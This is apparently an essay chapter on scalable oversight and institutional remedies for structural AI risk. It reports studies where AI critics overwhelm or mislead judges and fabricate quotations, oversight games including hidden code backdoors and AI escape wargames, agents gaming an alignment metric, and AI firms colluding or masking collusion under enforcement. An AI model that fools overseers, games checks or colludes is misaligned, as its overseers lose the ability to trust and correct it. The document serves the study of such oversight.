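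Until the researchers limited how much the critic could write, it won almost every case by overwhelming the judge with text. In one version, they instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations. A furniture company that rewarded its second reviewer for rejected reports should expect similar behavior, whatever the reviewer's instructions. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models leads to fooling the judge by default, unless developers restrict the players. The method also needs more computing power, and they have tested it only on mathematics.

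### When the overseer falls further behind

A director who can barely follow today's report may be unable to follow the next system's. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly oversight gets harder as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to stop it. They then fitted lines relating each side's skill to its general ability, measured by a public ranking based on users' votes. They used these lines to estimate how well oversight would work in a chain where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still.

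The table gives their estimates for a gap of 400 ranking points, at which voters would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
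| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest estimated success rate, but a judge could succeed half the time by guessing. The estimates fall further as the gap widens, except that debate levels off at about 50%. Checking a company's accounts for fraud probably resembles Backdoor Code at least as much as debate, because the flaw is inside a long document that is otherwise correct. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

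The figures depend on straight lines fitted to games between older models that were only role-playing, so they are a poor forecast for any real company. They are more useful for comparing types of oversight. In debate, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters gained little, which is the pattern an overseer would want.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in weak-to-strong training, in which a small model teaches a larger one. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the performance gap between the two models the student recovered, with 0 meaning it only matched its teacher and 1 meaning it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Starting from their result, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment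 task* reports that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the method in production.

The agents also gamed the measure in ways Anthropic hadn't anticipated, and the company concluded that the hard part of such research is shifting from having ideas to designing good tests. Research on closing measurement gaps thus had a measurement gap of its own. The research isn't hopeless, since Anthropic found the gap by trying the method on a real task, but an economy that relied on AI to improve its own oversight would need to keep making such checks.

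### Oversight already in use

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI uses an AI reviewer on every change its staff propose to its internal code, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. The reviewer does much better when it can see the whole code base rather than only the changed lines. A similar reviewer at the furniture company would presumably need the contracts and bank statements as well as the report.

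The approval figure doesn't show how many serious errors get through, and developers may like a reviewer that makes their work easier. Trębacz also warns that developers can rely on the reviewer too much and that models might learn to game its checks. The same model writes and reviews code, so it may miss its own mistakes. This resembles Christiano's 2021 story, in which the factory and its auditors worked together.

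OpenAI's coding agents ask for permission before they act outside a restricted workspace. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that answers those requests in place of the user. Previously, users had to choose between frequent interruptions and no checks. The reviewing agent adds oversight for users who would have switched the checks off, but removes human review for those who used to read the requests.

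### What better judgment would fix in an economy

Owners, voters and regulators now see much of the economy through profits, crime figures and waiting times. AI reviewers set against each other could let them ask about the actual outcomes. An investor could find out whether an adviser's river project had cleaned the river. A health minister could learn that patients who phoned in March didn't join the official waiting list until June. But in the four hospital economies, better information was enough only where people could still force a change.

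Oversight also requires someone who wants to know what it would find. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organization's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, and notes that organizations may forgo oversight because of cost or negligence. The furniture company's board may prefer a favorable report to an accurate one, especially if its rivals also publish favorable reports.

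The methods also don't determine whose judgment counts. Competent judges should agree on whether the wholesaler can return the furniture, because that is a factual question. They may disagree on whether the company had a good quarter, since shareholders may be pleased with a factory closure that ruined a town. If the developers train the system on the shareholders' verdicts, better oversight will make it serve shareholders more faithfully. Likewise, if the mayor is the only judge of a police system, better oversight will make that system serve the mayor more faithfully.

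A careful check of one company can also miss harm that many companies cause together. Each fishing fleet in the earlier example could report its own catch honestly while the shared stock collapsed. A reviewer with data on every fleet could raise the problem, but no single owner has much reason to pay for that.

Scalable oversight methods may even speed up the decline in dependence on people, because they are designed to use very little human time. If the furniture company once employed forty auditors and now needs one director for an afternoon, its reports may be more accurate than ever, but at least thirty-nine people can no longer refuse to sign them.

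### Would cheap oversight ease competition?

A defender of these methods can reply that the methods lower the alignment tax. A developer can carefully check a sample of decisions during training and then sell the trained system to thousands of firms, so each firm pays only a small share of the cost of checking. Elasky and colleagues' finding that a single critique provides most of the benefit of a debate also suggests that oversight could become cheap. If honest systems cost almost nothing extra, competition gives firms little reason to avoid them.

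The ten-firm game illustrates how cheap oversight would have to be. A firm there saves 3 by dropping review and loses only 0.5 from the resulting harm. Suppose AI reviewers prevent the same harm as human ones but cost 1 instead of 3. Each firm still gains 0.5 by dropping review, so all ten drop it and end up as badly off as without the cheaper reviewers. Every firm keeps its review voluntarily only if it costs less than 0.5.

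A smaller saving can still make a rule easier to enforce. To keep review in place, the expected fine must exceed 2.5 when review costs 3, but only 0.5 when it costs 1. The reply is therefore right that better oversight can weaken a multipolar trap, but in the middle range it can do so only with a law.

### Rules that are hard to write down

Oversight could also change what a law can require. Regulators often write narrow rules because inspectors have to apply them consistently. A rule might forbid a company from counting a sale as profit if the buyer can return the goods. An AI system could satisfy this rule by writing contracts that forbid returns but let the buyer sell everything back to a sister company.

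A broader rule would say that a report must not give an ordinary shareholder a false picture of the business. Shah and colleagues noted that such a vague rule becomes usable once developers can train models to arbitrary targets. Developers could train the furniture company's system on the judgments of people who apply the broad rule with help from reviewers who argue opposite sides. The regulator could then put a random sample of published reports through the same process.

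This is probably the best case for treating alignment research as a remedy for structural risk too, since a rule that covers every supplier would also stop a city from switching to a less honest one. But a vague rule gives the reviewers more to dispute. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to object to ambiguous wording even in mathematics problems, and they expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones when there is no clear right answer. An arbitrary target can also be a bad one, because the technique that trains one system not to mislead shareholders could train another to reassure them. The regulator would therefore still need the power to choose the target and inspect the suppliers.

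## Institutional remedies for structural risk

A regulator with those powers can also change companies' incentives, and people who call these scenarios structural mostly recommend this. They would change laws, prices, ownership and voting rights more than how developers train AI systems. The right change depends on the mechanism. The ten firms that dropped human review need a reason to keep it, while patients in the unstaffed hospital economy need some power over owners who no longer need them.

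### Changing what the ten firms gain

In the ten-firm game, a firm that drops review gains 2.5 whatever the others do, and the other nine lose a total of 4.5. Several familiar measures would change that incentive.

| Measure | How it changes the choice | When every firm keeps review |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on external costs | A firm that drops review pays 4.5, the harm it does to the others | Always, if inspectors catch every firm |
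| Liability | The other nine can sue for the 4.5 | If they win more than about 56% of the time |
| Common standard with a certificate | Customers pay more to firms that keep review | If the certificate is worth more than 2.5 to a firm |
| Binding agreement | A firm that drops review breaks a contract | If all ten sign and the penalty exceeds 2.5 |

Economists call a charge equal to the harm done to others a Pigouvian tax. Unlike a ban, it lets a firm drop review if the firm would save enough to compensate the others. A firm that would save 6, for example, would drop review and pay the tax. But officials have to know how large the harm is, because a charge that is too low, like the earlier fine of 2, doesn't stop any firm from dropping review.

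Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose such taxes in *Distributional AGI Safety* for markets where AI agents trade with each other. In their example, many agents search a shared database, and one agent fills it with near-duplicates that make everyone's searches more expensive and less accurate. The fee for adding an entry would rise with its similarity to existing ones, so an agent whose text was 95% redundant would pay a lot. They acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes useful, so a broader version of the fee would have to estimate what information is worth for each kind of problem.

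Liability is harder to establish because a court has to trace the harm to someone. The same paper proposes giving every agent a permanent identity tied to a legal owner and keeping a tamper-proof log of what each agent did. Agents would also deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently.

A log can't show who is to blame when harm comes only from the combination of many actions. For such cases, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a corporation. This could backfire if the members are rivals. Suppose each firm that drops review does 5 of damage to customers, and a court splits the total bill equally among all ten firms. A firm that drops review then saves 3 and adds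 only 0.5 to its own bill, which recreates the original trap. A corporation can avoid this because its managers can discipline a division that adds to the bill, but ten competitors have no shared management to do so.

If buyers can't tell which agents are safe, cheaper unsafe ones outsell them, and careful developers lose money. Certificates let buyers identify safe agents and pay extra for them, provided that someone can assess the risk in advance. Tomašev and colleagues say this isn't always possible for complex tasks.

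AI could also make agreements easier to check. A firm may refuse a contract because inspections would expose its business to rivals. Zero-knowledge proofs could help, because they use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. An agent could prove that it can afford a purchase without disclosing its budget. In principle, a lender could prove that an employee had approved every loan without showing anyone the loans. The proof would establish that the records contain the approvals, but not that the employee read the applications.

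Other researchers hope that AI negotiators could commit to values as well as contract terms. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that such commitments would cover many situations that contract drafters did not foresee. They leave open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have principles.

### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) tested whether enforcement changes what AI agents do. Two AI-run firms repeatedly chose how much to make of several products. They could collude by dividing the market, each specializing in different products to limit competition. The researchers ran the market 90 times each with no rule, with a ban on collusion written into the agents' instructions, and with enforcement. Under enforcement, one program watched the firms' output for signs of collusion, while another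 issued warnings, took fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm from the market.

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rule, 44% with the written ban and 5.6% with enforcement. When both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, there was more collusion with the written ban than without it. Under enforcement, the program issued 427 fines and acted at least once in 81 of the 90 runs, so the agents did not just start obeying. This fits the ten-firm game, where a promise has no effect but a large enough fine does.

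However, the program penalized concentration and specialization, and the researchers used the same two measures to score collusion. The agents may partly have learned to make the market look competitive. Profits fell by about 16%, which suggests that competition really increased, but fines also reduce profits. The prices customers paid would be a better test. Enforcement was also easy, because the enforcer could observe every firm's output and always collect its fines.

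### Designing markets for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade, partly separated from the human economy so that a crash among the agents would be less likely to spread. *Distributional AGI Safety* adds circuit breakers, which would slow or stop trading if, for example, the number of transactions suddenly jumped. Neither paper assumes complete separation, because a market that couldn't affect anything outside it would be useless.

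No single company can decide how separate the agents' markets are. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective action problem. It could easily become another multipolar trap, because a company that traded only behind strict barriers might lose business to one that didn't. Without coordination, they expect a large, poorly separated agent economy to emerge by accident.

Another of their proposals could help people who have lost economic leverage by giving every user the same amount of a special currency. Users' AI agents would spend it on bids for shared resources such as computing power. If two people wanted the same hotel room, one agent could give way in return for currency to spend on something its user cared about more. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an auction after which nobody would prefer anyone else's purchases to their own.

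Issuing everyone an equal budget of currency for their AI agents to bid with would give people buying power that doesn't depend on wages. But some agents would still bid more skillfully than others. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable agents negotiated better deals for their users. People with no agent wouldn't bid at all. Whoever issued the currency could also stop, so people would need some way to hold the issuer to its promise.

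Both papers are mostly proposals. *Virtual Agent Economies* calls for supervised pilots before anyone relies on its designs. These pilots might manage a campus energy grid, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water. A water pilot could be informative because farmers already know what it looks like when neighbours empty a shared supply.

### Power that doesn't depend on being useful

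Taxes and contracts against a trap don't help people whom nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response to gradual disempowerment:

- **Measure influence.** Track how much influence people and AI have over the economy, culture and politics, and look for warning signs.
- **Limit AI's influence.** Require human oversight, tax AI revenues progressively and encourage cultural norms that support human agency.
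- **Strengthen people's influence.** Make democratic processes more robust, keep AI systems understandable, and develop AI delegates that represent people faithfully and remain competitive.
- **Align the whole system.** Study how to keep human values in force across an "ecosystem" of people, institutions and AI.

Kulveit and colleagues don't present this as a finished plan. They warn that companies may get around limits on AI and that states under competitive pressure may not keep them, so some limits may only delay the problem. 80,000 Hours thinks it is still unclear which interventions would work best.

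Requiring human oversight preserves leverage only if the overseers can stop something. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three levels of oversight. AI overseers would watch every transaction, automated adjudicators would examine the ones they flagged, and human experts would see only the hardest cases. If agents made ten million transactions a day, the overseers flagged one in a thousand, and the adjudicators passed on one in a hundred of those, the experts would see a hundred cases a day. This may be a sensible way to catch fraud, but it gives all the human leverage to a few experts, and other people have none unless the experts answer to them.

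Spreading ownership would reach more people. In the earlier example of an economy where AI takes over all the work, the richest tenth's share of income rose from 46% to 70%. Suppose a public fund, in which everyone had an equal stake, owned 40% of the capital, and private owners held the rest in the same proportions as before. The fund would give the richest tenth 4% of the economy's income, and their own capital would give them 42%. Their total share would be 46%, the same as before automation.

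A 40% tax on returns to capital, paid out equally, would produce the same incomes as the fund, but private owners would still run every company, and a government could cancel the payments. If the fund passed its voting rights on to people, they could vote on how 40% of the economy's capital was used. If they could also sell their stakes, many might do so when they needed money, and ownership would become concentrated again. A ban on selling would prevent that, but the stakes would then be worth less to people in an emergency.

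### Paying companies for what they do for people

Edelman and colleagues want to correct the measures used at every level from the user to the stock market. They describe how a wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure in a recommendation system, then a count of daily users at the company, then quarterly revenue. They propose an AI intermediary that would bargain for a large group of customers and pay companies according to how much they helped those customers live by their own values. A gym, for instance, would earn money from its members' vitality instead of their membership fees.

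This would help with the measurement gap, and partly with lost dependence, because thousands of customers have more power when they bargain together, though they would still need money to bargain with.

The main evidence is about how to find out what people value. In an earlier study by Klingefjord and colleagues, AI systems interviewed people about how ChatGPT should handle difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The systems asked what people would focus on when choosing a response, and participants then judged which values were wiser in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a company would change its behaviour if an intermediary paid it to serve those values. Edelman and colleagues describe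 this approach to values as "still mostly theoretical" and say that manipulation of the measurements is an open problem.

The method also leaves out aims that are only a means to something else, and Edelman and colleagues give "acquiring wealth" as an example. This makes sense for finding out what a person ultimately cares about. But money and power protect people whom nobody needs, and a measure of well-being that omitted both wouldn't show that people had lost them.

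### Rules, rivals and reform

Institutional remedies use proxies too. If a law limited the share of corporate decisions that AI could make, companies could pay someone to sign whatever the AI recommended. A tax on AI revenue would encourage companies to classify that revenue as something else. Changing the rules therefore doesn't remove the measurement problem. Better feedback for AI systems has the same weakness, so this isn't a reason to prefer technical remedies.

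*Distributional AGI Safety* recommends using several safeguards that fail for different reasons. If four independent checks each miss one violation in five, all four will miss the same violation only about once in 600 cases. But if all four rely on the same log, they may miss every violation that is falsely recorded in it. A regulator therefore gains more from a different source of evidence, such as a visit to the hospital, than from a fifth program that analyses the log.

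A country that adopts strict rules may also fall behind. Edelman and colleagues accept that countries that rely on human decision-making could struggle to compete. They propose building AI representatives that can negotiate at machine speed on the basis of citizens' values. A city's representative might respond immediately when a company's AI sought permits for a project that would displace thousands of residents. This could keep regulation from slowing the economy, but it would also replace some of the officials who can now refuse such a project. Citizens would need to be able to inspect and dismiss their AI representatives.

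A large country can also apply its rules to everyone who sells there. A foreign company then gains nothing in that market by being less careful than a domestic one. This works reasonably well for consumer products, but hardly at all for weapons, and it doesn't protect the country's exporters.

The biggest difficulty is that the institutions under pressure have to reform themselves. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which governments keep responding to visible emergencies while people slowly lose their economic role. Elections continue, but representatives ratify what algorithms recommend. The scenario isn't evidence about any existing government, though it is easy to think of governments that put off slow problems.

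While it still depends on workers' taxes, a legislature could pass a law giving every adult voting shares in AI companies if taxes on wages ever fall below, say, a third of government revenue. Nobody would then have to notice the danger in time or win a new political fight. A later government could still repeal the law or change how it counts wages. The protection would be stronger in a constitution, or if people received some of the shares immediately.

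### Whose job is it?

Justin, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives petroleum as an example of a structural risk, because nobody can blame any one driver or oil company for rising seas, polluted cities and belligerent oil states. Justin argues that such risks get too little attention and that people have to act on them early, since there may be no single fault to correct later.

However, a company can be responsible for helping to reduce a risk even if it isn't to blame for it. A supplier in the production web couldn't stop the web by closing, but it could support a rule that bound its competitors, let inspectors see its data, and refrain from lobbying against the rule or the inspections. It still has these responsibilities if "structural" means only that it can't fix the problem alone. But if people take the word to mean that nobody in particular is responsible, the supplier can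 leave the problem to governments, and governments may wait for the industry. DeepMind had reasonable grounds for excluding structural risks from its 2025 technical plan, but somebody else has to address them.

The term "alignment" can also hide responsibility by making a political choice sound like an engineering target. An engineer may find that a hospital's AI manager is aligned because it does exactly what the owners want, but whether the owners should be able to close the hospital is a question for patients, voters and courts. Even if the target is "what people value", as in *Full-Stack Alignment*, someone has to decide what counts as a value and what happens when people's values conflict. The paper aims not to impose a single vision of a good life, but any working system would have to settle some of those conflicts.

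### What laboratories, funders and governments are doing

Recent funding partly answers Wei Dai's question about what a category changes. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for technical research, together with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British government's research agency ARIA and Google.org. The joint call, Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, states that focusing only on individual models is "insufficient". According to *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), a notice from the Israeli university Technion, *Distributional AGI Safety* was one of three papers that inspired the call.

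DeepMind began funding work on harmful interactions among many actors' AI systems about a year after excluding structural risks from its technical plan. The label "multi-agent safety" probably made the problem easier for a laboratory to adopt, because it suggests experiments that AI researchers know how to run. The label may also narrow the work, because it covers the *Institutional AI* experiment more naturally than a study of who should own AI companies.

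Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, drew a different boundary. Longview defined the problem as a small group gaining lasting control over everyone else, and asked for work on power concentration "rather than adjacent issues like AI safety". It expected most grants to start between $100,000 and $2 million a year. Its priorities included government revenue that no longer depends on citizens, oversight of AI in government, and faithful AI delegates, all of which overlap with Kulveit and colleagues' concerns. A researcher could propose much the same project on AI delegates to either Longview or a funder of gradual disempowerment research. But a project on an economy that nobody controls, like the production web, would have to explain its connection to control by a small group.

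The label has more force in European law because the AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" as the Act defines it. Companies that supply only modest, specialized programs to a production web could therefore avoid those duties.

These cases suggest that a label affects who can apply for funding, which experts take part and which companies have legal duties. They don't show that a different label would have led to more or better work, since nobody has compared similar projects under different labels. A new label also can't create the conditions needed to test these remedies. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that most groups of agents still work for a single company or person, so researchers have few real economies of competing agents to study.
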